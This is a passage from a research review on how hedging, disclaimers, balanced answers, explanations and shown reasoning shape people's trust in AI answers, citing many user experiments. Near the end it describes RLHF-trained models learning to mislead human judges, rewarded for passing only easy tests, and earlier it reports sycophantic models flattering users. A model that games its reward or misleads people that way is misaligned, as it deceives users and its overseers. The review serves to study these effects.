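In October 2023, researchers in Germany showed 508 adults a conversation with a fictional chatbot about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half also saw a general disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its information might be of poor quality. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller than the minimum the researchers had set in advance as meaningful.

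Inattention doesn't fully explain this. More than half of the participants failed a memory check on what they had been told about the data sources, but excluding them didn't meaningfully change the results. The supposed source of the information mattered much more than the notice. In a second experiment, with 1,059 people, participants rated their trust in the source of the same sunscreen information at 5.64 out of 7 when it was attributed to a scientist and 5.11 when it was attributed to the chatbot.

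Detailed warnings do lower trust. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026; not the team behind the capitals game) ran an experiment on health information with 500 people in the US. A comparison group of 116 saw only the standard notice that AI can make mistakes. The other 384 worked through a series of cards, each explaining one risk, giving an example of a bad health answer and asking how important the risk was. Both groups then read the same five ChatGPT answers to health questions.

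People who had seen the cards trusted language models less than the comparison group did, with average scores of 2.73 and 3.13 out of 5. Cards about health-specific risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks, but adding an explanation of how the models work had no clear further effect. The cards didn't make people more confident about when to use a model for health questions (3.85 against 3.97).

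The cards took time and effort, included examples of failures, and came from researchers instead of the model, so we shouldn't expect the same effect from a model that ends its answers with "I may be wrong". Because every participant in the comparison group saw the standard notice, the experiment can't show whether the notice itself has any effect.

### Competence, honesty and reliance

None of these experiments found that hedging a factual claim makes a model seem more authoritative overall. The strongest evidence is that specific hedges make people less likely to follow an answer, though the effect ranges from small to large depending on what other information they have. The sunscreen study suggests that general disclaimers have little effect on attitudes, but neither it nor the study of risk cards measured whether people followed the advice.

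The evidence suggests that hedges make a model seem modestly less competent. People had less confidence in answers from a system that sometimes wrote "I'm not sure", and less trust in one that expressed doubt about its reasoning. But neither result is a rating of competence. The closest measure in Kim and colleagues' study is a score that combines beliefs about the system's ability, integrity and goodwill. It was 3.90 out of 5 without hedges, 3.86 with "I'm not sure" and 4.00 with "It's not clear", and the differences could easily be due to chance. Because the score is combined, a gain in perceived honesty could also offset a loss in perceived competence.

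"I'm not sure" made people less willing to use the system. Their average willingness score was 2.91, compared with 3.25 without hedges. One participant felt unable to trust the AI because they found it "very non-committal".

The idea that hedging makes a model seem more honest is based almost entirely on research about people, and none of the chatbot experiments reports a separate effect of hedges on honesty. Readers also have to think a hedge is sincere for it to have this effect. Most of Kim and colleagues' participants thought a hedge meant the AI couldn't answer the question properly, but a few suspected the AI was protecting its credibility or avoiding blame. There is even less evidence that general disclaimers make a model seem more honest, since the notice in the sunscreen study didn't significantly change ratings of trustworthiness, which included integrity.

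*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) credits Xu and colleagues and Kim and colleagues with finding that reliable expressions of uncertainty can increase trust. The second attribution is doubtful, because trust didn't rise significantly in Kim and colleagues' study. Kim and colleagues do describe an earlier test of a music recommendation system in which accurate signals of confidence raised trust the most, but that benefit came from the signals' accuracy, and they could show high or low confidence. Uncertainty can also be displayed without hedged wording. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that showing uncertainty for individual words increased agreement with the AI.

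Hedges may still raise a model's authority indirectly, by making its unhedged answers more convincing. In Kim and colleagues' study, people who sometimes saw "It's not clear" agreed with 85% of the unhedged answers, compared with 81% in the group that saw no hedges. The researchers didn't test this difference, and it may be due to chance. In the version of the capitals game where Marvin's wording always matched its accuracy, reliance on boosted answers rose from 94% in the early rounds to 99% later, though the feedback could also explain that rise. If the effect is real, a model that hedged only its doubtful answers would seem more authoritative when it didn't hedge. Hedging at random would have the same effect, even though the unhedged answers would be no more accurate than the hedged ones.

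## Do balanced answers make a model seem more authoritative?

A balanced answer to a contested question, such as whether abortion should be legal, gives the reader no verdict to defer to. Critics argue that it can still make a model seem authoritative, because a calm survey of views seems to come from someone above the dispute. Experiments only partly support this argument. People on both sides of an issue mostly approve of balanced answers but prefer answers that agree with them, and the main studies didn't measure whether balance makes people more willing to defer to a model.

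### The illusion of neutrality

In *I had nobody to turn to*, Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026) apply two older arguments about apparent neutrality to chatbots. More than three decades ago, the feminist scholar of science Donna Haraway argued that all knowledge comes from particular people in particular circumstances. She called the illusion of seeing everything from nowhere the "god trick". D'Ignazio and Klein later argued, similarly, that data can seem neutral because the people who collected it are out of sight.

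Bertina and Shakeri (2026) argue in *Irresponsible Counselors* that users experience a model's advice as neutral and understanding, although no single person is answerable for it. They draw on research that treats algorithmic advice as a credence good, a product that buyers have to judge by surface cues because they can't observe its quality directly.

The argument is strongest for balanced answers. A newspaper column has a byline and a thesis, so readers know whose opinion it is and can disagree with it. A balanced answer has neither, even though its writer also chooses which sides to include and what to say for each. The answer on taxing the wealthy quoted at the start of this report gives two reasons for the tax and two against. It leaves out people who would rather tax land, and any estimate of how much capital would leave the country. Someone who follows the debate may notice these gaps,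 but other readers could assume the answer covers the whole debate and see the model as an authority on what reasonable people think.

Most of this is argument rather than measurement. Haraway wrote about science, and Bertina and Shakeri's paper is conceptual and mainly about personal advice. The closest measurement they cite is an experiment by Howe and colleagues, who showed people 50 dilemmas from newspaper advice columns with replies from both ChatGPT and the columnists. Participants rated ChatGPT's advice as more balanced, complete and helpful, but they still preferred to take their own problems to a human, so the higher ratings did not come with much deference. The two sets of replies also differed in many other ways, so balance may not explain the ratings.

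Some users describe chatbots as neutral. Hobbs and colleagues surveyed 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ+, about using chatbots for health and relationship advice. One lesbian participant in a rural, religious area would feel more comfortable asking "an unbiased, non-judging chatbot" than a person who might be biased. The survey is too small to show how common this belief is. The comment also suggests that the belief may not depend on balanced answers. This participant had only considered asking a chatbot about the subject, and expected it to be neutral because it wasn't a member of the local community.

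### Two-sided messages between people

Psychologists have studied a related question about human persuasion since the 1940s. In a wartime experiment, Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield played American soldiers radio talks arguing that the war against Japan would be long. One version gave only the arguments for this view, and the other also mentioned arguments against it. The two-sided talk worked better on soldiers who initially disagreed, and the one-sided talk worked better on those who already agreed.

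Later work found that the effect of mentioning opposing arguments depends on whether the speaker refutes them. For example, someone arguing for higher taxes on the wealthy can mention that critics expect investment to fall and leave it there, or can also explain why they think the critics are wrong. Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis, *How to Handle Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Messages*, compared both types of message with one-sided ones. On social and political topics, messages that refuted the other side were more persuasive and more credible than one-sided messages, while those that only mentioned the other side were less persuasive and no more credible.

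Advertising was an exception. Adverts that admitted a drawback without refuting it were more credible but no more persuasive, probably because people expect adverts to hide drawbacks, so an admission surprises them. If the same applies to chatbots, balanced answers should increase a model's credibility most among readers who expect it to be biased against them.

These studies are only loosely comparable to models, because their speakers still argued for a conclusion, which a balanced answer doesn't do. But a balanced answer resembles the messages that mentioned the other side without refuting it, and those gained no credibility on political topics. Balanced answers might even lose credibility, because people with strong views tend to see even-handed news coverage as biased against their side, a well-replicated finding known as the hostile media effect.

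### What both sides approve of

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) report the largest test of balanced answers from models. They recruited 7,434 people in the US and collected 208,152 ratings of AI answers on 20 issues, including abortion, gun control and taxes on the wealthy. They released the results as a dataset called PARETO.

The study starts from a definition of neutrality based on approval. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the average approval that an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ receives from the two sides of an issue. The researchers first discard any answer that another answer beats with one side without doing worse with the other. The answers that remain form the Pareto frontier, $\mathcal{P}(x)$. The most neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the sides:

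$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{P}(x)} |s_1(x,y) - s_2(x,y)|$$

Without the first step, an answer that both sides hated equally would count as perfectly neutral.

To get default answers, the researchers had five models each answer 200 questions from Reddit, many of them politically charged, in about 150 words per question. For the balanced answers, GPT-5.4 wrote one argument for each side, then condensed the two into an answer that gave both equal space and ended with the trade-offs. Each participant stated a position on four issues and read one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it or how. They rated their agreement with statements such as "I approve of this AI response" on a five-point scale, which the researchers converted to scores from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral and 0.75 means "agree".

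| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative argument (GPT-5.4) | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Liberal argument (GPT-5.4) | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced (GPT-5.4) | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama Maverick default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1 default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

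The balanced answer came closest to the study's definition of neutrality on 60% of the issues, and no other type did so on more than 15%. It scored 0.06 below an argument for the reader's own side and 0.21 above an argument for the other side. With an audience split evenly between the two sides, a one-sided argument would average 0.61 and the balanced answer about 0.69. This supports the earlier suggestion that raters who disagree with each other can, as a group, reward balance.

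The balanced answer gained less over GPT-5.4's default answer, scoring 0.08 higher with conservatives and 0.03 lower with liberals, so it mostly evened out approval between the two sides. The default answers may not have been one-sided, since post-trained models often present both sides without being told to.

Some participants objected strongly to the balanced answers, though the averages don't show it. On abortion, conservatives' approval of the balanced answer was 26% lower than their approval of an argument for their own side. On moving police funding to social services, liberals' approval was 14% lower. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people who object to the other side appearing at all. One participant rejected a balanced answer, saying "There is no place for school vouchers, period."

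### Fairness, trust and accuracy

People's fairness ratings were at most 2% lower for a balanced answer than for an argument for their own side. Stray and colleagues present this as good news for balanced answers, and it does suggest that people don't resent them much. But people also rated an argument that left out the other side about as fair as an answer that gave both sides equal space, so their fairness ratings must partly reflect agreement.

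After rating each answer, participants also rated how much they agreed that they could trust the AI behind it and that they would use it again. They agreed with these statements less than with the statement of approval, but the ratings were correlated, and the main pattern held for every statement. One-sided arguments therefore earned the most trust from people who already agreed with them. A developer who knew a user's politics could win more trust by agreeing than by being balanced, but balance works better when the developer doesn't know which side the user is on.

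Perceived authority depends more on whether a source seems competent than on whether people like its answer. In studies of news, readers who rate a story as fair also tend to rate it as accurate and complete. This gives some reason to expect that balanced answers make a model seem more competent.

Participants' written comments point the other way. Stray and colleagues had a model sort the comments on well-liked answers by the reasons people gave:

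| Reason for liking the answer | Default | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Presents both sides evenly | 29% | 66% |
| Impartial even when the reader disagrees | 19% | 40% |
| Respectful, neutral tone | 75% | 88% |
| Accurate and reliable | 24% | 13% |
| Takes a reasoned position | 20% | 9% |
| Supported by evidence | 10% | 3% |

People praised balanced answers for being even-handed much more often than they did default answers, but praised them for being accurate only about half as often. Participants liked more of the balanced answers (42% against 37%), yet praise for accuracy appeared in about 5% of all readings of balanced answers and 9% of all readings of default ones. One person who liked Grok's default answer on gun control was glad that it answered immediately, "without trying to sugar-coat it".

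So balance seems to make a model look fair more than knowledgeable. The comments are weak evidence for this, because someone struck by an answer's balance may not think to mention its accuracy. The balanced answers were also condensed to fit two arguments into 150 words, which left little room for evidence.

Approval and trust ratings don't show whether people deferred to the answers. Participants never had to act on an answer or decide whether to check it, and the researchers didn't measure the answers' accuracy. The researchers also chose issues on which most Americans already have opinions and asked participants for theirs first, which may have encouraged them to read as partisans. Readers who know nothing about a subject might find a balanced answer more authoritative than these participants did. The balanced answers came from a detailed prompt, so the results don't directly show the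 effect of balance that post-training produces.

Stray and colleagues acknowledge that approval isn't the same as truth, but they expect their definition to favour accurate answers because people will object to misleading arguments from the other side. They leave this for future work, and there is some reason to doubt it. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study often missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. A false claim that neither side recognises as false would not lower an answer's approval.

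### Whether readers can recognise balance

The illusion of neutrality requires people to see a model as neutral, and many Americans don't. In a study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, 10,007 Americans compared different models' answers to the same political question and judged which way they leaned, making 180,126 judgements on 24 models and 30 topics (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). Both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as leaning towards Democratic views. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reported that on 18 of the 30 questions, people saw almost every model's answer as left-leaning.

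The researchers also told models to take a neutral stance. The answers became more ambivalent, and people saw them as more neutral, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025). Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. This fits the idea that balance helps most with readers who expect bias against them, although the researchers didn't set out to test that. "Ambivalent" may cover hedging as well as balance, so we can't credit the result to balance alone.

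These findings are evidence against a strong version of the illusion, in which people take whatever a chatbot writes as neutral reasoning. But a slant is easier to see when people compare two answers side by side, and an ordinary user sees only one. People may also perceive a slant where there is none, since accurate information can favour one party's position.

People can also see bias in an answer designed to be balanced. In Stray and colleagues' study, participants strongly disliked only 4% of the balanced answers they read, but 45% of their comments on those disliked answers complained that the answer was one-sided or incomplete. The hostile media effect predicts such complaints, but they occurred in only about 2% of all readings of balanced answers.

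Readers can also make the opposite mistake and see an answer that takes their side as objective. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One version was told to treat the user's actions as justified, and the other to treat them as wrong. Some people who talked to the flattering version called it "objective" or "fair", and one participant praised guidance "free from bias".

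The researchers used a language model to search participants' written reflections for descriptions of the answering model as objective. It found them in 7% of reflections on flattering answers, which came from a model instructed to take the participant's side, and in 8% of reflections on critical answers. The difference could easily be chance.

This analysis was exploratory, and nobody asked participants whether the model was objective, so the low rates don't mean that few people thought it was. Both versions were instructed to reach a fixed verdict, so neither was balanced, and the study can't show whether people would recognise a balanced answer. It does show that people calling a model objective is poor evidence that it is. The flattering version also scored 8% higher on trust in its competence and 9% higher on trust in its morals, which is another case of agreement increasing trust without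 balance.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the version of the research published in *Science*, reports a later experiment that measured perceived objectivity directly. In it, 801 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. The researchers told some of them that an AI had written the reply and others that a person had. People whose reply took their side became surer that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. Both effects were stronger among those who saw the adviser as more objective, but neither differed significantly between people told the adviser was an AI and people told it was a person.

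This is the best evidence for the second half of the critics' argument, that a source which seems neutral has more influence. It isn't conclusive, because the researchers didn't control how objective the adviser seemed. People already inclined to accept the reply may have rated the adviser as more objective for that reason.

If seeming objective does increase influence, balanced political answers could make a model seem more authoritative on other subjects. Someone who has seen a chatbot treat both sides of the abortion debate fairly might be less inclined to check what it says about a drug's side effects. None of these studies tested this, but an experiment could give some people balanced political answers and others one-sided ones, then count how often each group accepts a false factual claim from the same model.

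## How far do non-expert readers overestimate the accuracy of answers?

Deferring to a model is a mistake only if the model is less accurate than the reader thinks. On factual questions, readers have overestimated the accuracy of some older models by around 20 percentage points, but the gap depends heavily on the model and on which questions the researchers chose. Studies more consistently find that readers struggle to tell right answers from wrong ones, which matters even when their overall estimate is about right.

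### Readers' confidence and the model's

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the US to estimate the probability that answers from three models were correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, from high-school to professional level, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. Each participant saw 40 questions with the model's answers, usually with explanations.

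The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, which participants couldn't see. For the exam questions, they took it from the probabilities of the option letters. For trivia, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability it gave to "true". The results for the 122 people who saw the models' ordinary explanations were:

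| | GPT-3.5 (exam) | PaLM 2 (exam) | GPT-4o mini (trivia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the chosen questions | 55% | 50% | 63% |
| Calibration error, model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error, readers | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Overconfidence error, readers | 0.220 | 0.229 | 0.084 |
| Discrimination, model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| Discrimination, readers | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |

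The calibration gap (the readers' error minus the model's) was 0.16 for GPT-3.5, 0.14 for PaLM 2 and 0.02 for GPT-4o mini. Although GPT-4o mini and its readers had errors of similar size, the model was mostly underconfident, while its readers sometimes overestimated its accuracy and sometimes underestimated it.

The readers' calibration and overconfidence errors put limits on their average overestimate, which the table doesn't give. The calibration error counts estimates that are too high and too low. The overconfidence error counts only those that are too high and multiplies each by the confidence, which shrinks it a little. For GPT-3.5, overestimates therefore account for at least 0.220 of the 0.264 calibration error, and underestimates for at most 0.044. So the average estimate was too high by between 0.220 − 0.044 = 0.176 and 0.264, or about 18 to 26 percentage points. The same calculation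 gives 17 to 29 points for PaLM 2 and 0 to 17 for GPT-4o mini.

When UC Irvine (2025) announced the study's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, it said that people "generally overestimate" the accuracy of language models, a broader claim than the trivia result supports. The researchers chose questions spread evenly across levels of model confidence, so low-confidence answers were more common than usual. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the chosen trivia questions right, but 85% of the 5,000 they came from. Readers' average estimate of its accuracy was at most about 80%, which would have been too low for the full set.

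PaLM 2 got 50% of the chosen exam questions right and 51% of the full set, so the choice of questions hardly matters for it, and readers did overrate it. GPT-3.5 is an intermediate case, with 55% of the chosen questions right and 63% of the full set.

Hard questions tend to produce overconfidence because confidence usually falls less than accuracy as questions get harder. Psychologists have long observed this in people, and *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in models. Their stated confidence averaged 88% while their accuracy was 79%, and the gap was wider on harder questions. Readers therefore probably overestimate accuracy less in ordinary use than in studies that use difficult questions.

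### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Readers were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones for all three models. Given one of each, they would be more confident in the right answer about six times in ten, little better than guessing. The models' internal confidence would be higher for the right answer about three times in four. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap.

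People who thought they knew a subject well did no better. For GPT-3.5, their discrimination score was 0.600, compared with 0.579 for everyone else, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the exam questions, participants also gave their own answers, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, slightly less often than the model, which was right on 39% of those questions.

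Longer explanations raised readers' confidence without improving their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (discrimination). In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long version had a median of 115 words and the short one 34. A third version gave only the answer and how sure the model was, in about nine words. Confidence rose with each increase in length, but discrimination was 0.54 for the long version and 0.57 for the third. Readers seem to have treated length as a sign of knowledge.

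### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

The second experiment also varied how sure the explanations sounded. The 179 participants saw explanations that began with wording such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and their confidence rose with each increase in stated certainty. The researchers assigned the wording without regard to the model's internal confidence. They then used the participants' ratings to simulate a model whose wording matched its internal confidence.

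The researchers simulated a version of GPT-3.5 that would write "not sure" when its internal confidence was 0.65 or lower, "somewhat sure" when it was above 0.65 and up to 0.75, and "sure" when it was higher. To do this, they kept only the ratings of explanations that happened to follow this rule.

| | Readers' calibration error, ordinary | Matched | Readers' discrimination, ordinary | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
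| GPT-3.5 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

Both gaps narrowed, and for GPT-4o mini, readers' calibration error fell below the model's own 0.141. But readers' discrimination remained worse than the model's in every case, partly because three phrases can't carry as much information as a probability.

These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers picked the thresholds that worked best on the same ratings. Averaged over all the thresholds they tried, GPT-3.5's readers had a calibration error of 0.203 and a discrimination score of 0.649, still better than with ordinary explanations. Nobody in the experiment used a model that consistently matched its wording to its confidence, so the simulation can't show how people would respond to one over time.

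The instructions also changed the content of explanations, as well as the hedges. GPT-3.5 had correctly answered that two carts have the same velocity after they collide and stick together. When the researchers told it to explain briefly why it was unsure, it ended by naming a different option as correct. Readers may have doubted such an explanation because it contradicted itself. However, the improvements were similar in a further experiment with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their original explanations to sound more or less sure. The wording therefore probably explains much of the effect.

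Matched wording didn't make participants' own answers to the exam questions more accurate. They could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know the right one. Someone with a search engine could have looked up the right answer.

### Medical answers from doctors and from GPT-3

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 answer 150 medical questions that doctors had already answered on the website HealthTap. Four physicians rated the accuracy of GPT-3's answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low. *NEJM AI* published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

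In the main experiment, 96 members of the public each read ten questions, each with one answer. The answers came from a set of 30 doctors' answers and 30 AI answers of each class, and participants didn't know whether a doctor or an AI had written them.

| | Doctor | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
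| Complete and satisfactory (1–5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Participants rated the high-accuracy AI answers significantly higher than the doctors' on validity, trustworthiness and completeness, and the low-accuracy ones about the same as the doctors'. Their willingness to follow the advice didn't differ significantly between the three types of answer, but they were only saying what they would do while imagining themselves as the patient.

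The doctors' answers were a weak standard in one respect, because they were informal replies on a website and participants found them harder to understand than the AI's. In a separate experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and were right about half the time.

The "low accuracy" label is also loose. Even an answer that one physician called accurate and the other three rated "maybe" counted as low accuracy. These physicians seem to have known that the answers came from an AI, which may have made them stricter. When six other physicians rated the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. Participants may therefore have been right to accept some of the low-accuracy answers.

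The experiment is better evidence that participants were poor at telling good answers from doubtful ones than that they overestimated accuracy. Perceived validity was only eight percentage points lower for answers that physicians doubted, but participants were not asked how likely each answer was to be right.

In a third experiment, Shekar and colleagues randomly labelled answers as coming from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI. People trusted high-accuracy AI answers more when these were labelled as coming from a doctor, but the label had no clear effect on their trust in low-accuracy ones.

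GPT-3 dates from 2020, and the models that Steyvers and colleagues tested came out between 2022 and 2024, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026. If a newer model got 90% of the same exam questions right, a reader who expected 75% would be underestimating it. Whether readers have become better at spotting the remaining mistakes is a separate question, which newer experiments address more directly.

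### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Some of the researchers who tested "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear" later studied what else in an answer affects reliance. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people in the US eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The researchers prepared an answer to each question with GPT-4o and presented it as coming from a fictional system called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong, and they varied in whether they included an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

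| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 45% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 53% |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 52% |

(The last column is the average of participants' accuracy when Theta was right and when it was wrong.)

When participants saw only the answer, they agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers caution that this is probably because of how they chose the questions. They kept only those that fewer than half of a pilot group answered correctly, so that participants would need help. Theta's wrong answers therefore often matched what people already believed, and agreeing with them didn't require much trust in Theta. The researchers add that the questions' difficulty may limit how far the results generalise.

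Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, but more with right ones. They also made people more confident in their final answers, whether or not Theta was correct. Sources worked better because they increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link to a source. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. The links may not explain the whole difference, because more careful people may have been more likely to click. The links were also real and mostly accurate, which isn't true of every link a model provides.

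Without outside help, readers were less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, but most still accepted it. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did this. The one about Brazil answered "yes" and then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil at roughly half. People agreed with 70% of the contradictory answers and 83% of the other wrong answers with explanations.

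### When the model shows its reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and chatbots often show users that reasoning or a summary of it. This text doesn't always match the process that produced the answer, though it may look like a record of it.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, describe two steps by which displayed reasoning encourages people to defer to a model. First, they argue, phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make the system seem to think. But people don't defer to everyone who can think, so users must also believe that the system is more competent than they are. Computers' reputation for precision and objectivity supports that belief.

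Lack and colleagues offer a conceptual argument, not an experiment, and they acknowledge that displayed reasoning doesn't necessarily increase deference. They still recommend discouraging people from asking models to give reasons for their answers, which goes further than the evidence supports.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied displayed reasoning using DeepSeek R1, a model from 2025. They gave eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam to high-school graduates, most of whom couldn't solve them. R1 answered half of the problems incorrectly. Participants earned a bonus for correctly judging whether each answer was right.

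| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% |
| Answer and full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| Answer and summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, which doesn't support the conclusion in the paper's abstract that reasoning makes people accept answers regardless of whether they are correct. The results for the one-sided argument fit that conclusion better. Each group had only 25 people, who judged about 100 wrong answers in total, so differences of a few points mean little.

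Even so, every group accepted between 57% and 66% of answers, when only half were right. People judged answers less accurately when they called R1's full reasoning helpful. They accepted 87% of those answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% accepted and 67% judged correctly when they called the reasoning unhelpful.

Readers may fail to spot bad reasoning when the flaw is something left out. In Park and colleagues' experiment on moral judgements, people reported an error in 69% of explanations that contradicted themselves and 66% of those with invented details, but only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in about 16% of sound explanations. Trust in the model averaged 3.23 out of 7 after a sound explanation, 2.86 after one with a missing step and 2.33 after a contradiction. Missing steps were also the most common flaw the researchers found in reasoning that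 models had produced on their own.

### When high trust is a mistake

Trust in AI information is common outside experiments. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025, asking each about two of six topics. The share who trusted the accuracy of chatbots' information at least somewhat was 63% for elections, 67% for health, 69% for legal matters, 70% for climate change and 71% for public services, but 38% for personal relationships. The share who trusted it "very much" ranged from 10% for relationships to 24% for climate change.

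People generally trusted chatbots less than experts, online search, and friends and family, but more than newspapers, television and social media. These figures may be a little high for the UK as a whole. The participants came from an online research panel, and 93% had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in another UK survey from 2026. Regular users were much more likely to trust the information.

None of this shows that people trust chatbots too much. If a model gets 90% of someone's questions right, a person who trusts it highly is reasonable, and one who expects it to be right 70% of the time is too sceptical. Accepting every answer from that model would lead to 10 mistakes in 100 questions, compared with 50 for Theta or R1 in the experiments. Palod and colleagues fixed the accuracy at 50% because people who trust everything from a nearly perfect model are seldom wrong.

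To show that readers overestimate accuracy, researchers would need to take questions that people actually ask, have readers estimate the probability that each answer is right, and check the answers. An average estimate above the share of answers that were right would mean that readers overestimated. The survey can't be used for this comparison because it didn't measure accuracy, and because "somewhat" could mean 60% to one person and 90% to another.

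The same data would also show whether people were more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. Someone who rightly expects a model to be wrong one time in ten, but doubts all its answers equally, must either check all of them or accept the mistakes.

Experience may not correct these judgements as it does with simpler machines. As Lack and colleagues point out, someone whose washing machine predicts when it will finish can compare the prediction with the actual time. Chatbot users seldom find out so quickly whether an answer was right, and someone who asks about a legal deadline may learn that the answer was wrong only after missing it.

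## Does alignment training widen the gap between accuracy and perceived accuracy?

Post-training can make answers more accurate, more convincing or both, so people's misjudgments of a finished model's accuracy don't show how much post-training contributed. Steyvers and colleagues, for example, found that people overrated GPT-3.5, but had no earlier version to compare it with. In the closest thing to a direct test, which used reading questions and computer programs, RLHF made people accept more wrong answers without making the models right more often. A later review of the code found problems that probably inflated the result for the reading questions.

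### What a causal test needs

To measure the effect of training, researchers need the same model before and after it, and questions with known answers. They also need people who judge the answers without knowing which are right or which version of the model wrote them. If $A$ is the share of answers that are right and $J$ is the share that people judge to be right, training changes people's overestimate by

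$$\Delta = (J_{\text{after}} - J_{\text{before}}) - (A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}})$$

The overestimate grows only if apparent accuracy rises by more than real accuracy. An invented case shows why it helps to look at more than one measure:

| Out of 100 answers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 70 |
| Right and accepted | 45 | 60 |
| Wrong and accepted | 25 | 20 |
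| Overestimate | 20 | 10 |
| Share of wrong answers accepted | 50% | 67% |

People end up with fewer false beliefs after this training, even though each remaining wrong answer is more likely to get past them. A rise in the share of wrong answers that people accept is therefore not enough to show that training did harm overall. (The overestimate is not the same as the calibration gap, which none of the experiments below compared before and after training.)

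### More approval without more accuracy

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) came closest to meeting these conditions. The reading questions came from QuALITY, a dataset of passages that average about 5,000 tokens. For each question, the model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. The programming problems came from the APPS benchmark. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

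The researchers used Llama 2 7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder 7B for programming. They fine-tuned both on example answers, then trained them further with reinforcement learning. The "before" version was the fine-tuned model, so the experiment measures only the effect of reinforcement learning, the last stage of post-training.

For the reading questions, two reward models were tried separately. One learned from people's judgements of arguments about this kind of question, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. For programming, the model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests. This was similar to how people checked programs in a pilot study, where they used only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. The two-test reward correlated with human judgements better than true correctness did (0.59 against 0.49), and nearly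 as well as one person's judgements correlated with another's (0.63).

The judges were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question and could see the passage, and ten computing and engineering students, who had ten minutes per program and could run tests of their own. They earned more for correct decisions. The results, before and after reinforcement learning, were:

| | Reading, specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
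|---|---|---|---|
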